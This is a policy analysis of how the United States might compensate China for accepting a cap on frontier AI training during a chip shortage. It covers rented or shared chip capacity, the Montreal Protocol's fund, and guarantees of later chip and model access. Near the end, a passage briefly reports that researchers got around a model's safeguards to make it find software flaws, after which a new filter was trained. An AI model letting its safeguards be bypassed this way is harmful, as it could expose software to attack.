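The countries would have to decide where to put the chips. The host can switch them off, inspect them or seize them, so each side would prefer them on its own territory. A third country that deals with both, such as Singapore, is a possible compromise. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 1.28 million chips need about 1.8 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, so they would probably have to be in several places.

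They would then have to allocate computing hours. A training run needs a reserved block of chips, and 1.28 million chips would be enough for 39 simultaneous runs at a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP. Customers' queries are easier to schedule because they can run on any chips that are free. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so American data centres could serve Chinese users while most Americans are asleep. This might cost the data centres' owners fairly little, although laboratories already use spare hours for research.

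The lender would also want rules about what the borrower may run and a way to check compliance. The agreement could allow inference and any training below the ceiling. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' workloads to make sure that nobody uses shared chips to train high-risk models. How much a cloud company can see depends on the service. Some providers give customers direct control of the hardware, while others offer ready-made tools, which are easier to supervise but restrict what customers can do. China would presumably want direct control. Its companies could at least run their openly downloadable models on American chips without revealing secret ones, but the host might still learn a lot about their users.

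| | Rented cloud capacity | Jointly run facility | Physical transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | United States or a partner | A third country | China |
| Who allots the hours | The cloud company, by contract | A joint board | China |
| Who can see the work | The cloud company | Inspectors from both countries | China, plus any agreed inspectors |
| Who can cut off access | Washington | The host, or either country if the rules allow it | Nobody outside China |
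| What China keeps if the deal ends | Nothing | Whatever the host releases | All the chips |

Renting would be the quickest to arrange, because Chinese companies have done it for years. Before the Commerce Department's November rule, they rented about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad. Restoring that access would be valuable to them, but Beijing could object that Washington was demanding concessions for something it had just taken away. Dennis and colleagues warn about this kind of bargain, in which a leading state restricts a technology that would have spread anyway, then eases the restriction in return for an agreement that preserves its lead. In this example, the offer would raise the capacity China can use by half, from 2 million H100-equivalents to 3 million, but that would only return China to its position before November.

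A jointly run facility would give China some control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which countries would share the cost of a large computing cluster and possibly of new chip factories. Concentrating development in one institution might also make it easier to keep safe and secure. In a halt, members would have to contribute chips they already owned, so most of the chips would come from the United States. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield imagines a joint project for the United States and its allies and leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases. That would be too late for a limit that needs China's signature at the start.

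MIRI's draft agreement would bring large groups of chips into sites monitored by American and Chinese inspectors. If both governments accepted that, sharing some of the sites would be a fairly small further step.

### What existing schemes can teach

Several governments already share computing capacity with researchers. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists the American National AI Research Resource, the European Union's EuroHPC and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure as models for a scheme that would serve developing countries. It recommends published eligibility rules, independent review, and open standards that let users move their work to another provider. Dennis and colleagues note that the existing programmes are mostly in rich countries.

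These programmes offer tested ways of dividing up computing hours, but they give users little power over how the computing is run. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that public computing in the United States and Europe now operates at a large scale but is far from being governed by its users. A university can accept that arrangement, but China probably wouldn't if the facility were meant to compensate it for agreeing to a treaty.

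American chip agreements with the Gulf states are closer to a bargain between governments. President Biden's "diffusion rule" would have sorted countries into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration wanted a simpler replacement, and that chips could serve as leverage in deals with individual countries. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a campus of up to 5 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run the data centres. That November, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

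At roughly 2.5 H100s per chip, the two approvals came to about 175,000 H100-equivalents, a seventh of what it would take to bring the ratio of American to Chinese stocks to 4 to 1. The buyers also paid for the chips. The agreements show that governments will accept American supervision in return for chips, and that a country can host chips that another country's companies run. But Washington's advisers want to limit the quantity even for friendly states. CNAS (2025) recommends building secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep either from overtaking the United States in computing. Washington seems unlikely to offer a rival better terms.

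### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) makes compensation part of a larger agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep non-members from undercutting the rules. The sharing would compensate countries for accepting the other two commitments. Countries could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved capacity for inference, training for their own experts, and cash.

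O'Keefe's agreement depends on being able to cut off countries that break the rules. The United States and its allies could do this because they contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. During a halt there would be few new chips to withhold, but his plan also covers cloud computing and the models themselves, so some of the threat would remain.

Reserved inference capacity looks like the most useful item on his list. Under a run ceiling, extra chips are valuable mainly for running more copies of a model. A country such as Kenya or Brazil could get this benefit from borrowed capacity, without owning a large cluster, if it had the necessary electricity and internet connections. Dennis and colleagues point out that about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

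In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues similarly propose encouraging countries to join by offering security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions if that fails. The offer could be enough for states that could not afford large training runs anyway. O'Keefe wants recipients to take the lead in saying which benefits would attract them. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, argue that there is still no systematic way of providing such benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, add that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who gets them.

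It is unclear whether China would receive any of this compensation. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. Dennis and colleagues think that if the United States were extremely dominant, it might offer competitors limited benefits to reassure them that it would respect their basic economic and security interests. They expect this to be harder than sharing with partners.

### Whether shared chips strengthen a rival

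American opponents of such a deal would say that it arms the country it is supposed to restrain. Rules on how China uses the borrowed chips would only partly answer this objection. Suppose Chinese hospitals and online shops moved their AI work onto 1.28 million borrowed chips, and inspectors confirmed that those chips did nothing else. China could then give the same number of its own chips to its armed forces. Only a rule covering all of China's chips could prevent this, and the United States would have to accept the same rule for its own.

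O'Keefe also warns that a country might accept chips and models, then leave the agreement without returning them. Renting avoids this problem because the chips stay with the lender. But the lender can then leave the agreement just as easily, so the choice between renting and transfer partly determines which country has to trust the other.

More competitors could also make development less safe, according to Dennis and colleagues, because companies under pressure may skip safety tests. The effect may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry would be more worrying, and that description fits China fairly well. An equal run ceiling reduces this danger considerably,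 because neither country could use the extra chips to train a model larger than the ceiling allows. It doesn't limit cyber operations or surveillance with existing models.

Any payment worth having strengthens the country that receives it, so the objection can't rule out compensation altogether. But it does count against paying in chips, because they also reduce American security. In the earlier example, the freeze was worth 4 points to the United States, and China needed at least 2. Suppose Washington gives China chips worth 3 points and loses another point in security for each point it pays. It would lose 6 points in total, more than it gains from the freeze, so it would refuse. If it gave China the same 3 points in lower tariffs, it would lose only about 3, and both countries would sign. Washington should therefore prefer to pay in things that don't help China compete in AI, and Beijing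 will probably want the opposite.

### How the Montreal Protocol won over China and India

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987, governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

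Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay the cuts by ten years. In the meantime, its use could grow up to that level. This allowance was generous. About a decade after the treaty, India produced less than 20,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, or about 0.02 kilograms per person, according to Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*.

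China and India still refused to join. Rich countries had caused most of the damage, and both governments wanted hundreds of millions more people to have refrigerators. After the ten years, they would also have to use substitutes that foreign chemical companies had patented. The two countries could have undone much of what the others achieved. If their combined population of about 1.9 billion had used 0.3 kilograms per person, the total would have been 570,000 tonnes a year. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* gives consumption in 1986 as 1.16 million tonnes, weighted by the damage each chemical does.

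UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* records that China and India attended the June 1990 meeting in London as non-members. The members agreed to phase out the main chemicals completely by 2000. They also created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply, with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. The Fund covered only the extra cost of complying, such as converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Developing countries had half the seats on the committee that decided how to spend the money.

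China joined the Montreal Protocol in June 1991 and India a year later. Seventeen countries joined between the London decision and the members' third meeting, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*.

Trade restrictions also gave China and India a reason to join. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, as Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains, and members were preparing to ban imports of products such as refrigerators from those countries. China and India had stayed out even though the restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987, which suggests that the Fund made the difference. But the ban on products was due only in the early 1990s, so the threat to their trade was growing at the same time as the Fund was being offered. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol*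 concludes that access to the Fund was a major reason for China's ratification.

The same study found that the Fund at first paid for individual projects, which left large loopholes, and that paying for a plan covering a whole industry worked much better. This is probably because a country paid by project could take money to convert one factory while another expanded. If the United States paid China to stop large training runs, it would be wise to pay for compliance across the country, since developers could otherwise move a run to another data centre.

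The sums were small for an agreement of this importance. By 2012, according to UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012), the Fund had supported over 6,000 projects and activities worth more than $2.5 billion, or about $120 million a year for the whole developing world. Even the then-record replenishment described in IGSD's *Progress in Paris to Phase Down Super Greenhouse Pollutants* was only $507.5 million over three years.

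The cost stayed down partly because developing countries used little of the chemicals to begin with. They could also buy substitutes, so the Fund did not have to compensate them for the chemicals' full value. The ten-year delay let them wait while companies in rich countries developed those substitutes and lowered their price.

The Fund also paid much less than some countries had expected. *The phase continues* (Sharma, 1995) reports that India had hoped for $2 billion and had received just over $10 million. Development Alternatives puts the cost of India's programme at about $1.6 billion, compared with $24 million approved over four years. India stayed in the protocol, so either the estimates were too high or other reasons for membership, presumably including the threat of trade restrictions, outweighed the missing money.

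Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, doubts that other treaties can copy the Protocol. Copying it would be even harder for chips. Transferring 1.28 million of them at 2025 prices would cost about 16 times what the Protocol's Multilateral Fund had spent by 2012, and no substitute does the same work. Sharing chips with China would also raise security concerns that helping it make better refrigerators did not.

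The grace period is easier to copy because it doesn't require the leading state to hand anything over. A freeze could, for example, exempt any country with fewer than 2.5 H100-equivalents per thousand people. The United States has about 42 per thousand and China has 1.4, so China could increase its stock from 2 million to about 3.5 million. If the American stock stayed at 14.4 million, the ratio between the two would fall to roughly 4 to 1. India could grow to about 3.6 million, but only after production resumed, because it has no accelerator factories of its own.

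During a three-year halt, China's factories would not reach the 3.5 million limit, but they could still bring the ratio down to the 4.2 to 1 calculated earlier as American chips wore out. A transfer of 1.28 million chips would bring it to about the same level on the first day. Under the halt, the United States would not transfer any chips, but it would give up the chance to stop China from adding more.

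## Guarantees of chips and model access after the shortage

The United States could also delay compensation until factories reopen. China would accept the training limit during the halt in return for guaranteed access to chips and models afterwards, and no chips would have to leave American data centres in the meantime. This compensation is the easiest to offer, but China would find it the least credible because the United States would already have much of what it wanted by the time it had to provide the access.

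### Why a late payment is hard to believe

A freeze that starts with a war over Taiwan helps the United States most while TSMC is closed and Chinese factories could otherwise be adding chips. Once TSMC reopens, American companies will want every chip it can make. China's threat to start adding chips again will also be weaker, because the United States could add them much faster.

Washington would still have some reasons to honor its guarantees. If it feared an AI accident, it would need China to keep complying with the training limits, and breaking a promise would make it harder to persuade other states to accept the next one. Finke expects great powers to keep an agreement of this kind mainly to protect their reputations. He thinks reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which he considers uncertain.

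In the earlier example, a freeze that cut the risk of an accident from 10 to 6 percent left China 2 points worse off and the United States 4 points better off. A promise worth 3 points to China makes up its loss only if China thinks the United States is at least two-thirds likely to keep it. A promise worth 6 points needs only a one-third chance. But if the United States has to give up a point for each point it delivers, keeping the 6-point promise would take more than the 4 points it gained from the freeze. The United States would sign only if it expected to break the promise some of the time, and China could figure that out.

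### What Washington could promise

The most direct guarantee is a reserved share of the first new chips. The lagging state should prefer a share to a fixed number, because world computing capacity keeps growing. For example, the AI Diffusion Rule, an American export rule of January 2025, allowed most countries about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that this allowance would equal only about 6,400 of the chips on sale by 2027.

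Negotiators could instead make the national limits converge. Suppose the United States may train on 7.2 million chips and China on 1 million, half of what each has, and China's allowance rises by 1 million a year. The ratio of the allowances falls from 7.2 to 3.6 after one year and to 2.4 after two. But China has only 2 million chips, so after the second increase it would have to make or buy more to use its full allowance. If it couldn't, it would gain little from the higher limit.

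A limit with an expiry date ends on that date unless the members renew it, so the leading state doesn't have to deliver anything and can't break the promise by doing nothing. Finke likes fixed terms because anyone can tell when they have run out and many treaties have used them, but he worries that companies would spend the last months preparing larger training runs and lobbying over the renewal. The date matters to China. If the limit lapses while TSMC is still closed, Chinese factories can use the time to narrow the gap, but if it lapses after TSMC has recovered, China is released just when American companies can add chips much faster.

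An expiry date can also work against the state behind. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended for a year its "affiliates rule", which had extended export restrictions to companies connected with those on its blacklists. BIS set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 "absent a future extension", and Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* suggested that the rule could remain a bargaining tool in trade talks with China. The state behind has to ask for more time when a concession like this is due to lapse, whereas the leading state has to ask when a limit will lapse unless both sides renew it.

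Continued access to American models would be the quickest benefit to provide, and it could begin during the halt. It wouldn't change the ratio of chip holdings, but it would use American chips, which would be scarce until production recovered. Washington could also end it faster than any of the other benefits.

### A 30 percent share of the new chips

Suppose that the halt ends with 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China. As factories recover, the two countries together receive 2 million new chips in the first year, 6 million in the second and 16 million in the third. If China's share is s, then after N million new chips the ratio is

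(14.4 + (1 − s) × N) / (2 + s × N)

| Time since production resumed | New chips so far (millions) | Ratio if China gets 30 percent | Ratio if China gets 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| One year | 2 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Two years | 8 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| Three years | 24 | 3.4 | 8.2 |

If China received 30 percent of new chips, the ratio of American to Chinese computing would eventually come close to 7 to 3, or 2.3 to 1. A 10 percent share would widen the gap, because China needs about 12 percent of new chips to keep its relative position. A 10 percent share could still be better for China than no agreement, because China got only about 6 percent in the ordinary year considered earlier, when the United States added 108 units of computing and China added 7.

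The table leaves out wear, which would make the ratio change somewhat faster because old chips would count for less. It also does not specify whether Huawei's chips count towards China's share. If they do, and Huawei makes 400,000 a year, the higher of the two outputs considered earlier, they would make up two thirds of China's 600,000 chips in the first year, and the United States would owe only 200,000.

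China would wait a long time for the promised chips. Transferring 1.28 million existing chips would bring the ratio to 4 to 1 during the halt. On the 30 percent schedule, China would reach that ratio only after receiving three times as many chips, about four months into the third year of recovery. Two thirds of the 7.2 million chips due to China would arrive in that third year, so the promise would be hardest to keep near the end.

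### Ways to make the promise hold

One safeguard is for a third party to hold what the leading state has promised. This works badly for chips during a halt, because stored chips would sit unused and the new ones don't exist yet. Money is easier to deposit, and China could receive it if deliveries fell short. But at the 2025 price of $31,250 per H100, the third year's deliveries alone would be worth $150 billion, and Washington might forfeit a much smaller deposit to keep the chips. Beijing also might not trust a European bank to hold the money, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

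A trained model suits this arrangement better because it can be copied without giving up the original. A neutral body could store the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and release them if access stopped. China would still need chips to run the model, and a stored copy would soon be out of date. American companies would also worry that someone might steal it.

China could ask several suppliers for promises, so that South Korean memory or Dutch lithography machines kept arriving if Washington stopped American deliveries. But American export law covers many foreign products made with American technology. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes new rules of this kind from December 2024. Washington can't use such rules without limit. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to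 Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) calls applying them broadly risky and warns that allies Washington shut out might relax their own controls on chipmaking equipment. Promises from several suppliers would therefore give China little protection against an American reversal unless the other suppliers opposed it.

The United States could veto any penalties that came before the UN Security Council, but China could impose its own. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that Western manufacturers buy mostly from China. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend their newest restrictions for a year, including those controls and the affiliates rule. The threat worked because each country needed something from the other. That dependence weakens as each finds other suppliers, and both are spending heavily to do so.

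Finke mentions proposals for a more deliberate kind of dependence, in which the members of an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding them. A government would have a strong reason to deliver the promised chips if the other side held such a key. But the key would also be an obvious weapon in a crisis, and neither government seems likely to hand one over.

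A right to leave if deliveries stop is easier to agree on. China would want it in writing, because a state generally can't withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes. But leaving wouldn't make up for the lost time. If a three-year freeze had kept China from adding 400,000 chips a year, it would be 1.2 million chips short, and its factories would need another three years to make them.

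Negotiators could reduce this loss by letting Chinese factories keep working while inspectors sealed the new chips in warehouses in China. If American deliveries later failed, China could break the seals and bring the ratio down from 7.2 to 4.5, ignoring wear. Washington would object that China could break them for any other reason, as North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon reactor in 2002.

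### Tarapur, Budapest and the fuel bank

In 1963 the United States agreed to supply enriched uranium for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, India, for 30 years. In 1978, four years after India's first nuclear test, Congress passed a law barring such exports to countries that didn't accept inspections of all their nuclear plants. India refused the inspections and argued that a new American law couldn't change an existing contract. President Carter pushed through some final shipments in 1980, and then the supply ended.

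India's Tarapur reactors kept running because France took over the fuel contract in 1982, with the consent of the United States, which wanted the quarrel to end. China and Russia supplied fuel later. By the early 1990s the main suppliers had together adopted the American inspection rule, which made fuel for Tarapur harder to find. In its 2007 nuclear agreement with the United States, India obtained American support for a fuel reserve that could last the lifetime of its reactors, and a promise of help in finding other suppliers if deliveries were interrupted.

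India and the United States each had grounds to say that the other had broken the bargain first. A guarantee to China would invite the same dispute, particularly if a war over Taiwan had caused the halt. Congress could pass a law against supplying the country that had started the war.

Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory after the Soviet Union broke up, but Russia kept control of the launch codes. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" for the English text so that the United States would have no duty to defend Ukraine. The remedies were consultations and an appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine could not respond by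 reversing its own concession, because the last warheads had left in 1996.

Russia did keep a less well-known part of the deal. Under an agreement of January 1994, it sent fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in return for the uranium in the warheads. The shipments in each direction overlapped, so either country could stop if the other did. The security promises, which were meant to be permanent, were not tied to a continuing exchange of this kind.

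The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to solve the problem that India had at Tarapur. The agency owns 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium there, enough to run one large reactor for about three years. It bought the fuel with donations from governments and a private foundation, and received it in 2019. A country can buy the fuel if its usual supply fails, it can't find a replacement on the market, and the IAEA has no open questions about its nuclear activities. No single supplier can veto a sale, but the agency had to arrange transit through Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked. No country is known to have bought fuel from the bank.

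Uranium keeps its value in storage for decades, but a bank of chips would lose value as the world's stock grew. A bank of 1 million H100-equivalents would hold 5 percent of the world's 20 million while production was halted, but only 2 percent after the stock had grown for a year at its usual rate of 2.5 times. The bank would be most useful during the halt, but few owners would give up chips to fill it then. Its managers could rent out the chips and recall them when a country qualified for help, though the customers would then lose their computing power at short notice.

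### American access rules since 2025

The AI Diffusion Rule was an attempt to set in advance how many chips most countries could have. It divided countries into three groups: a favoured group of 18, a large middle group with a cap for each country, and a group, including China, that got no chips. Companies from the middle group could exceed their country's cap if they met strict security requirements. CSIS puts the higher limit for these companies at about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 at the end of 2027. A government could also double its country's cap through an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but the rule described no way to join the favoured group. India and Israel, both in the middle group, complained.

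The AI Diffusion rule's main requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. In the meantime, exporters had to know which older controls still applied. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* describes May 2026 guidance confirming that a 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign branches remained in force.

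Many countries benefited when the United States abandoned the caps. But the rule that formally ended them also introduced a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Department considers likely routes for smuggling. At the start of 2025, a Malaysian company could buy advanced chips without a licence. It then faced a cap that never took effect, and it now needs a licence.

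The rules on sales to China changed faster. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within American export limits, but in April 2025 the US government told the company it needed a licence to sell the chip in China. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

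In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Financial Express notes that Nvidia gave no public reason for ending its shipments in November.

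Beijing was blocking the chips as well. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, attributes this to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, since the price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000. A promise of American chips is worth less to Beijing, which would sign the agreement, than to Alibaba or ByteDance.

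The January policy would also be a poor basis for a reserved share. Its cap on sales to China amounts to a third of the two countries' combined total, so it would allow a 30 percent share. But the policy covers only chips no more powerful than the H200, and it requires that exports not harm American supply. Almost any export in the first years after a halt would break that condition, so Washington would have to change its rules before deliveries could start.

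The suspension of access to American models in June 2026 was more abrupt. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either one without permission. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the order came in a private letter and applied even to foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

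The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, but the company trained a new filter. Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of approved American organisations, while foreign partners were still waiting.

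National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the suspension the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. It lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the motive seems to have been security rather than bargaining. But a foreign government that depended on either model would have lost access within hours, and no contract with Anthropic could have prevented that.

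### What a state offered a guarantee today would conclude

None of these American rules was a treaty promise to China, so Washington may be less willing to break such a promise than the rules suggest. Its dealings with the United Arab Emirates have been steadier. Washington improved the country's export status in July 2026, some months after approving chips for G42, and the November rule kept the better terms. But the Emirates are a partner, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* finds that Washington increasingly uses export controls as a foreign policy tool, which suggests that access will depend on how good relations are between the two governments.

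China should therefore put little weight on deliveries that are years away. If the halt lasted three years, the 30 percent schedule would not bring the ratio to 4 to 1 until more than five years after signature, which is longer than an American presidential term. A treaty would be more durable than a regulation, but a later president could still withdraw from it.

States with less to bargain with would probably look for alternatives. CSIS expected some countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle group to build modest AI systems of their own, helped by openly available models, because they would resent depending on Washington's goodwill. They couldn't buy the chips for this during a halt, but they might still sign a limit that expired on a fixed date, since they would lose little by waiting.

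China has more to gain by negotiating over what it would keep if the promise failed. Suppose it thinks the United States is only 50 percent likely to deliver the chips, which are worth 3 points. The promise is then worth 1.5 points, less than the 2 that China needs. If sealed chips in Chinese warehouses would be worth 1.5 points after a broken promise, the deal is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 points, and China can sign. With the sealed chips, it could sign if it thought the chance of delivery was anything above one in three. The sealed chips would also give the United States a reason to keep delivering, because if it stopped, China could put 1.2 million more chips to work within weeks.
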